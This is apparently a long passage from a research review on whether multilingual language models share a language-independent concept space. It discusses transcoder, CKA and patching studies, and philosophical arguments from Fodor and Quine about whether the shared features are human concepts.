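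### Sharing without a common vocabulary

The question first came up with BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. A multilingual version learned from Wikipedia in over 100 languages, without matched translations, yet it could learn a task from English examples and then do it in another language. One popular explanation was that strings such as "DNA" and "Paris" appear in many languages and link their vocabularies.

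Wu, Conneau and colleagues tested this in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), using eight-layer models of the same type, each trained on English and one other language. To remove the strings the two languages shared, they added a language label to every word, so that English "Paris" and French "Paris" became different tokens. In other versions, they gave each language its own copy of some layers. They then trained each model on English examples of a task and tested it in the other language. The scores below are the percentage of correct answers on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score about 33%.

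| What the two languages share | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| Everything except identical strings | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| All layers, but not the token vectors | 72.7 | 63.6 | 60.8 |
| Token vectors and layers 4–8 | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| Token vectors and layers 7–8 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| Layers 7–8 only | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 |

Shared layers mattered a great deal, while identical strings had little effect. Similar subject matter wasn't essential either. Replacing Wikipedia with general web text for the second language, while keeping Wikipedia for English, lowered the average score on this task by only 1.4 points.

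Wu, Conneau and colleagues suggest that a model saves capacity by representing similar meanings in the same way. Riemenschneider and Frank later proposed something similar about compression in BLOOM. But every model in these experiments learned English, so the results can't show whether English was necessary for a shared representation.

### Adding Japanese

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) applies the logit lens to three models trained on different amounts of Japanese. Llama-2 was trained mostly on English, Swallow is an English-centred model with further training on Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained from the start on a balanced mix of English and Japanese. In Llama-2, the middle layers decoded only to English. In Swallow and LLM-jp, they decoded to both English and Japanese, with higher probability for the one more closely related to the output language.

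A fixed English pivot (hypothesis A) doesn't predict this result, because the intermediate language would then be English whatever the output language. A model could in principle have two pivots and choose between them, but hypothesis C, a concept space closer to some languages than to others, explains the result more simply. If the hidden states lie near both English and Japanese, a slight push toward the output language could decide which word the lens shows. The mixture of English and Chinese in Qwen3-Omni also fits hypothesis C.

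Swallow is the more informative of the two Japanese models because it started out English-centred. Its readings in both English and Japanese suggest that later training can change which language the middle layers resemble. However, the lens favours languages with many whole-word tokens, so differences in tokenizer vocabulary could also explain the Japanese readings, as well as the weaker English readings in Aya-23 and Apertus. To separate the effects of training data and vocabulary, researchers would have to change the training mix while keeping the tokenizer fixed.

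### Training with less English, and with none

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues varied the share of English in the training data in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, which first appeared in November 2025. They trained five 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters each. Four were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text and the other languages sharing the rest equally. The fifth was trained on only the other four languages, in equal shares. The researchers also trained four smaller models, with four layers each, on translated short stories.

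All the models used one tokenizer, which the researchers built from equal amounts of the five languages. Even the 90% mix is less lopsided than Llama-2's training text. German makes up 2.5% of the mix, about 15 times its share in Llama-2, but the corpus is much smaller, so this share is only about 89 million tokens.

The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model on activations drawn equally from all its languages. This avoids using an English-only dictionary, which can make a shared concept look specific to English. They gave each feature a multilingual score, which is the entropy of its activity across languages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active only in German scores 0, one equally active in French and German scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. For the main results, Harrasse and colleagues used the 100 sequences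 that activated each feature most strongly, and gave more weight to features that were active more often.

In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the output. The model trained without English followed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B also showed the rise and fall, apart from a jump in the last layer that the researchers attribute to the transcoder's training.

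They also traced individual prompts. For "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers used groups of multilingual features in all five languages. Predicting a preposition, such as "of" after "It was a piece", depended mainly on language-specific features. Similarly, Schut and colleagues found that in Llama and Aya the lens often shows English for nouns and verbs but seldom for grammatical words. In the 90% English model, some of the circuits for other languages had no group of English features in the late layers, which is hard to explain if the model always produces an English word first.

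Even a feature for commas would score close to 1, though. The matching curves therefore show that multilingual features are concentrated at the same depth with and without English, but not that these features respond to the same meanings or that two models contain the same ones. The traced prompts come closer to testing meaning, but there are few of them, and the researchers grouped the features by hand.

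The reported rise in overlap with English features, from 77% to 84%, needs more caution, as does the 89% overlap among the other languages in the 20% English model. These figures are for language-specific features, and under the published definition, a feature is French only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are French. A feature could then belong to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences came from each, so the overlap should be close to zero. The researchers may instead have calculated how much of each language's text activates the feature. That would allow large overlaps, but the features would no longer be specific to a language. Until someone resolves this, the rise is weak evidence that English draws other languages toward it.

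### Is the shared space a property of the architecture?

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is "a fundamental architectural property". Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the pattern doesn't require English or any other dominant language. Attributing the pattern to the architecture would require varying the architecture while holding the text constant, and they varied only the text. All their models are transformers that predict the next token and pass every language through the same layers, so the training task or the sharing of layers could be responsible instead.

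The four-layer models are also transformers, and their score hardly changes from layer to layer. The researchers suggest that the pattern needs a minimum model size, but these models also learned from different text, so depth may not be the reason. They could still share representations across languages despite the flat score, because a very shallow model might have to do its multilingual and language-specific processing in the same layers. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully tested how much the results vary with random starting values.

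The most useful untested case is a model trained mostly on a language other than English. The model without English had balanced training data, so no language in it could take English's place. If the training data were 90% French and the tokenizer stayed the same, the hypotheses would make different predictions. Under A, the middle layers should decode to French words, including grammatical ones. Under C, they should decode to French mainly for nouns and verbs, and concepts extracted from French text should work best when researchers insert them into other prompts. Under B, a neutral concept space, French should have no such advantage.

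### Why the dominant language still performs better

A model can be worse in Arabic than in English even if all languages use the same middle layers. Harrasse and colleagues find problems in converting text into the shared representation, within that representation, and in converting it back into text.

Converting the shared representation into a particular language depends on a small number of late features that track the output language. Many are active on 50–100% of the tokens in their language, and they take input from early features and the token vectors. When the researchers switched off these features for one language and added those of another, the word in the new language moved well up the ranking, but making it the top prediction usually took further changes or a search for the right strength. Dominant languages had fewer such features than the others, which fits the idea that English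 is the default output, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and needs fewer features to select it.

To find out what a model lacks in a language it handles poorly, the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and then updated its feature dictionary. The features that changed most were in the last layers, and afterwards they raised the probability of words in the language being trained. As with the retraining of final layers by Tamo and colleagues, this doesn't prove that the weakness originated in those layers.

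Tokenization still makes Arabic input harder to process when a model is trained on equal amounts of text in each language. Arabic words take 1.97 tokens on average and English words 1.53. The tokenizer usually splits "reading" into "read" and "ing", which both have meaning, but it splits the Arabic word for "radar" into three pieces that don't match the word's structure. The researchers counted 89% of Arabic fragments as having no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of English ones. The first few layers therefore have to reassemble Arabic words before connecting them to a concept.

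The third problem appears with the prompt *The opposite of "men" is "*. One group of features relates men to women, and another copies "men" from the prompt. In Arabic, the 90% English model lacked the first group and failed. The 50% English model had this group, and Arabic made up 12.5% of its training text instead of 2.5%. So a model can have the usual curve of multilingual scores and still not connect a particular Arabic word to the shared features, because an average over thousands of features is too coarse to show such gaps.

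When the researchers added the missing group and weakened the copying features, the model gave the right answer. They tried strengths from 1 to 30 and kept the ones that worked. A strong enough push toward "women" would probably produce that word no matter why the model had failed, so the intervention shows only that the model can use these features when something activates them.

### Models that share neither text nor parameters

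In all the experiments described so far, one network processes several languages, and sharing a network could itself make their representations similar. The Goldfish models remove that possibility because each was trained on a single language, with its own text, vocabulary and parameters. A 2026 workshop study, *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, reports that the representations of translated sentences are arranged similarly across these models. It also reports that copying a hidden state directly from one model into another shifts the second model's predictions in the expected direction, most strongly in early and middle layers. Zhou and colleagues examined the same family of models in more detail, and their controls support the claim about similar arrangement but cast doubt on the claim about copying.

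Both studies measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose that $X$ holds one model's hidden states for a list of sentences, one per row, and $Y$ holds the other model's states for the translations. After the average has been subtracted from each,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

The score is 1 when the two sets of states have the same shape, even if one is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues shuffled one of the lists so that each sentence was paired with one that was not its translation. These are their averages for the last layer:

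| Models | What they compared | Translations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, nine languages | Whole sentences | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Goldfish, nine languages | Individual matched words | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Five larger models from different research groups | Whole sentences | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The five larger models, with roughly a billion parameters each, cover English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. They differ in design, so a common Goldfish recipe can't explain the similarity. Among the Goldfish models, those for languages with similar grammar were more alike. The English-German pair scored 0.82, while the Chinese-Arabic pair scored 0.64.

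Some of the gap between translations and shuffled pairs may have little to do with meaning. A translation tends to match the original in length and in how many names and numbers it contains, and shuffling removes those matches too. A stricter baseline would pair each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length that contains the same number of names.

A high CKA also doesn't mean that one model could use the other's hidden states. Suppose an English model stores France at $(1,\ 0)$ and Japan at $(0,\ 1)$, and a German model has the same layout turned by 90 degrees, with France at $(0,\ 1)$ and Japan at $(-1,\ 0)$. Copying the English model's state for Japan into the German model would give it the state it uses for France.

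Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for the rotation that best fits one model's states to the other's:

$$W^{*} = \underset{W^{\top}W = I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert XW - Y \rVert_F^2$$

The condition under "arg min" allows only rotations and reflections, so $W$ can't stretch or bend the layout. They fitted a separate $W$ for each layer and pair of languages, using about 4,000 translated sentences, and tested it on held-out sentences. At the last layer, the nearest state in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without $W$. More flexible mappings, which could also stretch or bend the layout, found the correct translation about 81% of the time.

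The patching test used 30 countries and their capitals. For example, the researchers ran the English model on "The capital of France is" and took the hidden states at the last token of "France". They rotated these states and, from a chosen layer onwards, substituted them for the country's states in a German prompt about another country's capital. They then checked whether the German name for France's capital became more probable. Each language pair had 870 combinations of countries.

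| State placed in the German model | Share of cases in which the new country's capital became more probable |
|---|---|
| The German model's own state for that country | 98% |
| The English model's state, rotated | 85% |
| Random numbers with the same statistics as the English states | About 50% |
| The English model's state, not rotated | Below 50% |

Across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, rotated English states succeeded in 66–85% of cases, and the models' own states in 76–98%. Unrotated states did worse than random numbers, as in the France and Japan example, where the model outputs the wrong country. This conflicts with the workshop study's claim that direct copying works. The two tests may differ, but the later study has better controls, and nothing in separate training would make two models use the same directions for the same country.

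Zhou and colleagues write that the rotated states flip the German model's answer. This overstates their result, because they measured whether a capital's probability rose, which can happen without the capital becoming the top answer. They also chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the German rate was 80%.

The chance level is also uncertain. When the researchers asked for a country's continent, inserting random numbers succeeded in only 5% of cases and inserting rotated states in 53%, so 50% isn't a reliable baseline for every question. A more informative control would be to insert the rotated state of a third country. If the rotated state for Japan also made "Paris" more probable, it would be transferring only the information that the prompt concerns some country, not which one.

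### What could make separate models agree

Pressure to save capacity can't explain why the French Goldfish model's layout resembles the English model's, because the French model's parameters didn't have to encode English as well. Stray English text in the other corpora can't explain it either. In a check of 5,000 lines from each of the main non-English corpora, at most 0.1% of the lines were English.

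A multilingual model's shared space may therefore have two causes. Each language's text leads to a similar layout, and training on the languages together aligns those layouts. That would explain two results from the BERT experiments that seem to conflict. Wu, Conneau and colleagues found that separate single-language models were almost as similar under CKA as two languages within one model. Yet when English and Chinese shared only the top two layers, hardly anything learned from English carried over to Chinese. CKA ignores rotation, so it can rate two layouts as similar even when their orientations differ. If English and Chinese representations reach the shared layers in different orientations, those layers can't apply what they learned from English to Chinese.

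Capacity may still matter for this second part. Once the layouts line up, a single circuit for antonyms can serve every language, which saves space. On this account, the layouts can line up without English, but if English makes up 90% of the text, the shared layers will adapt mostly to English, and the model will have to use them for the other languages too. The shared space would then lean toward English, as hypothesis C proposes. None of these studies has tested that step directly.

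Zhou and colleagues suggest that separate texts produce similar layouts because of the structure of language and of the world it describes. Texts in any language mention Paris near France and rain near clouds, and a model that predicts words well has to reflect this. But French and German web pages also cover the same football tournaments, films and wars, and some are translations of the same original. Two models could agree because they learned from similar websites, and agree much less about subjects those sites treat differently.

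The BERT experiment with Wikipedia and general web text shows that the two languages don't need the same kind of source to develop a shared representation. Common subject matter could still explain the result, since both sources cover many of the same topics, and so could the network that the languages shared. A stronger test would train single-language models on text about different subjects, such as French law and German cooking, and compare how they represent everyday sentences about neither subject.

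## Are the shared features human concepts or the model's own abstractions?

A feature can respond to the same texts in thirty languages without matching any concept that speakers of those languages have. Anthropic describes its findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku as evidence of "conceptual universality", a shared space of meanings where thinking can happen before the model puts it into a particular language. Lindsey and colleagues, who did the research, argue more narrowly that if the same features activate on translations of a text but not on unrelated texts, the model must represent the input in a format that is unified across languages. That format could consist of human concepts or of abstractions that only the model uses.

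### The argument from translation

Getting from a unified format to human concepts takes an argument like this one:

1. Shared features respond to a text and to its translations, but not to unrelated texts.
2. Translation preserves the human concepts in a text.
3. So the shared features are human concepts.

The claim about features holds on average, but not for every feature. In Karne's tests of Gemma, for example, some features stayed inactive on Serbian sentences that matched their labels.

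Even if both premises were exactly true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. They would show only that the features depend on something that translation preserves. A good translation preserves concepts, but it also keeps names, digits, the order of topics and much of the tone. A feature could respond to any of these, or to several unrelated concepts at once.

### Three features for three concepts

Suppose a model has three concepts and three features, each of which is either on (1) or off (0):

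| Concept in the text | Feature 1: dog or invoice | Feature 2: invoice or Tuesday | Feature 3: dog or Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Invoice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each concept has its own pattern, and the French "chien" produces the same pattern as "dog", so the feature overlap between a text and its translation is 100%, compared with a third for texts about different concepts. Later layers can also recover each concept. For example, $(f_1 - f_2 + f_3)/2$ equals 1 for a dog and 0 for an invoice or a Tuesday.

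This code also passes the causal tests, even though none of the three features means "dog". Replacing the dog pattern with the invoice pattern in a French prompt would produce "facture" (invoice), and averaging the dog pattern over five languages would leave it unchanged.

The code can be ambiguous when a text mentions more than one thing. A text about a dog and an invoice turns on all three features, and so does a text about an invoice and a Tuesday, so the model couldn't distinguish them. Most real text mentions many things, so training would tend to avoid such codes. Graded activations would reduce the problem, because the patterns could add up to (2, 1, 1) for one text and (1, 2, 1) for the other.

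Training a sparse dictionary also discourages the mixed code, because training penalizes activity and the mixed code uses more than it needs. Suppose each feature adds a direction of length 1 to the hidden state, and these directions are at right angles. Describing a dog with features 1 and 3 takes a total activity of 2. A single feature pointing along their sum would need an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so a dictionary with room for a dog feature would tend to learn one.

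But this calculation is about the dictionary, not the model. The dictionary would contain a dog feature whether the model represented dogs separately or by combining two mixed features. If the model used mixed features, the dictionary's directions for "dog" and "invoice" would have a cosine of 0.5, even though the concepts are unrelated. Researchers could look for unexplained similarities like this as evidence of mixing.

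Successful swaps of single concepts are also evidence against mixed codes, but weaker evidence than they seem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". But they swapped groups of features they had assembled by hand, and a mixed code would pass the same test if the group contained the whole pattern. Changing one feature at a time is a stricter test. Turning off feature 3 in the dog pattern leaves (1, 0, 0), which fits a dog and an invoice equally well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is therefore better evidence for a feature that matches one concept, because raising it alone changed how Claude described itself.

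The Texas experiment also suggests that a circuit's categories may differ from ours. Replacing Texas with a place that wasn't a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention, which Lindsey and colleagues think may be because the features for such places fit less naturally into the circuit. A person would probably apply the same concept of a capital to a state and a country, but the model may treat the two somewhat differently.

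Both replies are weaker because researchers mostly study the features they can name. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools, and describe their labels as very rough. Whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which they can't interpret. They chose labels and groups before measuring the effects of their swaps, so they couldn't fit a label to a result, but they could still pass over features that have a strong effect and no obvious meaning.

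### A feature for six plus nine

One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is close to a real example of an abstraction that passes the translation test. When the model adds 36 and 59, the feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in text with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, the model used it to predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for nine plus nine, the model predicted 1998.

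A French or Chinese translation of that citation would keep the digits, so the feature would probably be active in every version. But hardly any reader of the citation thinks of adding six and nine, and a translator who copies "36" and "1995" isn't preserving that idea.

People can still understand the feature. Schoolchildren learn that six plus nine is fifteen, and anyone can follow its use in the citation once somebody points it out. The unfamiliar part is the range of situations in which the model applies this arithmetic. Many features may be like this, which would make being a "human concept" a matter of degree.

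### Hand, arm and "ruka"

Translation doesn't always preserve concepts, because languages divide the world differently. The Russian word "ruka" covers both the hand and the arm. If someone in a Russian novel hurts her ruka, an English translator has to choose between "hand" and "arm", which adds information that the Russian didn't contain. Translating from English into Russian can remove the same distinction. A feature that responds to "ruka", "hand" and "arm" could represent the hand, the arm, or the whole limb.

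Linguists who compare languages also have to make such choices. *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data* (2025) describes a database of words that express several meanings, such as "ruka". Its compilers converted entries for "arm or hand" into 360 entries for "arm" and 360 for "hand". They split "brother" into four concepts, according to whether he is older or younger than his sibling and whether that sibling is a man or a woman. These four concepts are convenient for comparing languages, but an English speaker who mentions a brother usually isn't thinking of any of them.

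Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that the goal of a lossless mapping between languages is misconceived in principle for some kinds of concept, such as honorifics. Part of their evidence is that translation failures vary with language family and with the amount of data available for a language. We would also expect failures to vary with the amount of data if models had seen too little text in some languages, so that pattern doesn't show that the concepts themselves resist translation. The argument from honorifics is stronger. If one language requires its speakers to mark respect and another doesn't, no single sentence in the second carries exactly the same information as a sentence in the first.

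### How far word meanings agree

Cases such as "ruka" might be rare exceptions. Two large studies of human languages reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015), in *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, used dictionaries of 81 languages to see which meanings share a word. They started from 22 meanings for things in the sky and the landscape, and linked two meanings when a language had one word for both. Lakhota links "sun" and "moon" because "wi" means both. They then grouped the languages by region, climate and other factors, and built a network of these links for each group. The networks had more structure in common than chance would produce. In every group, for example, "sea" and "salt" were closer to each other than either was to "sun". Youn and colleagues found no significant influence of culture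 or environment, and attributed the shared structure mainly to universal features of human cognition and language use.

The agreement is weaker than that conclusion suggests. One of their measures is how often two groups of languages disagree about which two of three meanings are closest. The Americas and Oceania disagreed on 56% of these triplets, while random arrangements would disagree on about 67%. Differences between groups were no larger than those between random samples of languages. This could mean culture has little effect, or that 22 meanings and 81 languages are too few to detect a moderate effect.

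Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared how languages use words for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They trained word vectors on each language's Wikipedia, so that words used in similar contexts had similar vectors. For each word in language $i$, they found its 100 nearest neighbours and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were similarly close to its translation in language $j$. The alignment score is

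$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{i \to j} + r_{j \to i})$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between the two lists of similarities, starting from the neighbours in one language or the other. The English "beautiful" is close to "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). For the French "beau", the corresponding figures are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20, so the pair aligns poorly in that direction.

Words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28, and "feather" and "branch" only 0.12. As a benchmark, English words compared across two collections of English text averaged 0.53. Measurement noise alone wouldn't explain why alignment was also higher between languages whose speakers have similar cultures, even after Thompson and colleagues controlled for geography and the history of the languages.

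When they used shared word senses as their measure, they too found no significant link with culture. They suggest that languages may extend words to new senses in similar ways but use those senses at different rates. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Their own measure correlates only moderately (0.33) with human judgments of Dutch and English translations, but better than shared senses do.

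The measure could also count a difference in subject matter as a difference in meaning. If Wikipedia articles in one language mention dogs mostly as pets and those in another mostly as hunting animals, the neighbours of "dog" will differ even if the word refers to the same animals. Translating "dog" therefore usually preserves the concept if a concept is whatever a word refers to, but preserves only part of it if a concept also includes the word's relations to other concepts.

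Later work confirms the link with culture but disagrees about which meanings vary most. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023) compares 35 languages and finds that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones, whereas Thompson and colleagues found no relationship with concreteness. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, used vectors from two older multilingual models for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. The relations between concepts had an average correlation across languages of only about 0.09 in one model and 0.07 in the other, though this was still better than chance. Words for nature and motion agreed least. But Wang and colleagues gave the models single words without context and read only the final layer, which usually contains more language-specific information. They also treated the models'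 vectors as a guide to how speakers organize concepts, so using their results to judge whether a model's concepts are human would assume the answer.

### What models do where languages disagree

A model that handles both English "hand" and Slavic "ruka", which can mean hand or arm, could divide the concepts as one language does, keep the finer distinction, or blend the two divisions. Studies have found examples of several outcomes, mostly by examining what models write rather than their middle layers.

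Models often impose English senses on other languages. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, took 100 English words with many senses and had GPT-4o translate them into nine languages. They then asked 16 models, entirely in the target language, for five meanings of each translated word. The French "cravate" means a necktie, but one model wrote that trees were "liés avec des cravates" (tied together with neckties), as though the word had all the senses of the English "tie". A judge model checked the meanings against dictionaries and rejected 20% of those from Apertus-70B, the best performer, and 41% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, the worst. About 70% of the rejected meanings appeared in English dictionaries under the original English word.

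These rates don't describe ordinary writing, because the task makes models invent meanings when a word has fewer than five. The 70% figure may also include coincidences, since an invented meaning can match an English word by chance when that word has dozens of senses. Checking the same meanings against a dictionary of a third language would show how many of the matches are coincidences. Still, the "cravate" sentences are hard to explain without English, and they are what we would expect if the model's representation of "cravate" were too close to that of the English word "tie".

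Language models can keep distinctions between emotions that only one of their languages makes. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) studied models trained only on Korean and English. They compared 19 Korean and 27 English emotion words that have no one-word translation with emotion words that do. They put each word in the sentence "I am X" or its Korean equivalent and measured how similar its vector was to that of the nearest word in the other language. The untranslatable words scored lower in 94% of comparisons from Korean to English and 97% from English to Korean. If the models merged each untranslatable word with its closest counterpart in the other language, the two groups should score equally.

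However, the vectors came from the first layer, the last few layers or a separate sentence-embedding model, rather than the middle layers, where languages share the most features. The distinctions could exist in the first and last layers but be less clear in the middle ones. Untranslatable words may also be rarer, and models tend to align rare words less well.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, did change the middle layers. They extended an experiment by Dumas and colleagues, which patched averaged concepts into a translation prompt, to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. Their source languages excluded English and both languages of the prompt, which avoids the earlier problem of having Chinese on both sides. Patching worked early in training, but some apparent improvements came from a change of sense. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado",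 and the model translated it as "avocado" until patching changed the answer to "attorney". Similarly, the translation of the Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow".

The researchers did the averaging themselves and left out French when the prompt was in French. The other languages' words for "lawyer" don't mean "avocado", so the average never included that second sense, and its absence doesn't show that the shared space keeps only the senses that languages have in common. The model's unaided answer, "avocado", shows that it had access to the French ambiguity. Its errors under patching are more informative. It gave a term that was too general, such as "drink" for "liquor", more often than one that was too specific. A concept assembled from several languages may lose detail, though a small model's limited vocabulary could have the same effect.

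For more abstract concepts, models' judgments sometimes vary with the language of the prompt. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) reports that Copilot gave opposing answers in English and Japanese on whether someone knows how to do something, each matching the usual judgment of that language's speakers. If both groups are right about their own word, a model that gave the same answer in both languages would be wrong in one of them. By contrast, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found that prompts in Chinese did not make models categorize things the way cross-cultural psychology associates with East Asia. This may mean that the relations between the terms being categorized stay fixed whatever the input language.

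A model with a shared representation can still divide the world into concepts in more than one way. None of these experiments traced a word such as "ruka", which can mean "hand" or "arm", through the middle layers, where the distinction between the two could come from the context, from English or from both.

### What "language of thought" means

Anthropic writes that its findings suggest Claude has "a kind of universal 'language of thought'". The philosopher Jerry Fodor made that phrase famous with *The Language of Thought* (1975), but he meant something more specific than a space of concepts shared between languages.

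For Fodor, thinking is computation on inner symbols that have a grammar. The meaning of a complex thought depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together. This explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor also argued that people can't acquire this inner language by learning a public one. To learn what "dog" means, a child has to form a hypothesis about it, and needs a language to form it in. He concluded that a large stock of concepts must be innate.

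Claude learned its features from text, so they can't support the claim about innate concepts. Feature overlap also doesn't show that the model's representations have a grammar. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could activate the same features for dogs, men and biting, and so overlap completely, but they express different thoughts. A model that understands both must represent who bit whom, but a list of its active features may not show how. Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a similar objection to neural networks in 1988. They argued that if a network merely associates concepts, being able to handle one of these sentences doesn't guarantee that it can handle the other.

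The traced circuits come somewhat closer to what Fodor meant. In the antonym prompts, researchers could replace either the operation or the word it applied to without changing the other, which suggests that the model can recombine separate parts. Claude also completed the code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. Its features for adding 4 and 5 normally promote the answer "9", but other features signaled that a multiplication was still to come, and the model used the 9 as an intermediate step. This reuse of a part within a larger whole resembles a grammar, though a few examples don't show that the model's thinking is generally built this way. The sharing of features across languages that Anthropic describes is closer to the old idea of an interlingua than to Fodor's theory.

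### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The philosopher W. V. Quine questioned whether there is always a fact about which concept a translation preserves. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", since all three are present whenever a rabbit is.

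The linguist could point to an ear and a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But the word the linguist translates as "same" might instead mean "belongs with". By adjusting the translation of other words, the linguist can make either reading of "gavagai" fit everything the speakers say. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit all the evidence and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

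The same problem applies to feature labels. A feature that activates on every text about rabbits also activates on every text about undetached rabbit parts, so both labels fit. Researchers can see a model's activations, whereas Quine's linguist could observe only behaviour, but they still have to interpret what the activations mean. Someone could again keep the "undetached rabbit parts" label by reading a "same" feature as "belongs with".

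Quine's rabbit example differs from the case of the three features, where a researcher who labels feature 1 "dog" can discover the mistake by testing the feature on invoices. If Quine is right, no such test would distinguish rabbits from rabbit parts, because the two interpretations predict the same activations.

Quine's argument applies equally to other people, so it doesn't favour the view that models have alien concepts. If it rules out saying that a feature means "rabbit", it also rules out saying that a neighbour's word does. It removes the assumption that each sentence has a single, determinate concept for translation to preserve. We can still apply a more modest standard by asking whether the feature responds and affects behaviour as the human concept would across a wide range of situations.

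### Where the shared structure comes from

There are three main accounts of what language-independent features represent.

On one account, the shared features are human concepts that the model learned from text, which reflects how the people who wrote it divide up and associate things. Wang and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which a language model's representations matched people's judgments of similarity and helped predict brain responses to pictures of objects. Senses borrowed from English also fit this account, since the model applies a division that English speakers made. But text contains what people say about their concepts, not the experience behind them. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) reports that text-only models arrange colours in a way that reflects how languages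 talk about them but only weakly matches how similar they look to people. The match was best in the intermediate layers and collapsed toward the output.

On another account, the features reflect the structure of the world, which any capable learner would find. The best evidence for this is that the Goldfish models had similarly arranged representations, even though they were trained separately and had no text or parameters in common. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) provides weaker evidence from a translation model's vectors for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. Subtracting a constant shift for each language raised the ratio of the distance between different concepts to the distance between translations of the same concept from 1.15 to 2.46. This evidence is weaker because the model learned from matched translations, in which people had already decided what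 counted as the same meaning.

The strong form of this account also fits human vocabularies poorly. If the world imposed its divisions on every learner, words for animals, plants and landscapes should agree most closely in meaning across languages. In Thompson and colleagues' data, they agree much less than words for numbers and months, which depend on counting systems and calendars that people invented. Languages could still differ in which of the world's regularities they have words for, and a model with enough data might learn some that no language has a word for.

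On the third account, the features are abstractions specific to the model that help it predict text, given its architecture and training, and only partly overlap with human concepts. The feature for six plus nine is the best candidate so far, though each of the three accounts explains part of it. The sum is true for any learner, writing numbers in base ten is a human convention, and using the last digits to predict a journal's year of publication seems to be specific to the model. Different features may therefore need different accounts.

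Four kinds of experiment could help to separate them:

| Experiment | Human concepts from text | Structure of the world | Model-specific abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model design and train on text from cultures that divide a subject differently | Features follow each culture's division | Features stay the same | Features may change in ways that match neither culture |
| Keep the text and change the architecture or the random starting values | Features stay the same | Features stay the same | Features change |
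| Train on images or sensor readings without any language | Many of the features are missing | The same features appear | Different features appear |
| Ask people to predict when a feature will activate, choosing features for their effect and not for their labels | People usually succeed | People succeed where they have noticed the same structure | People often fail |

The last experiment most directly addresses the bias toward features that researchers can name. It would need to include weak activations and unrelated texts, since the passages that activate feature 1 most strongly might all be about dogs. Training without language is harder to interpret than it looks, because people choose what to photograph and where to put sensors, so a model trained on holiday pictures would still learn partly from human interests.

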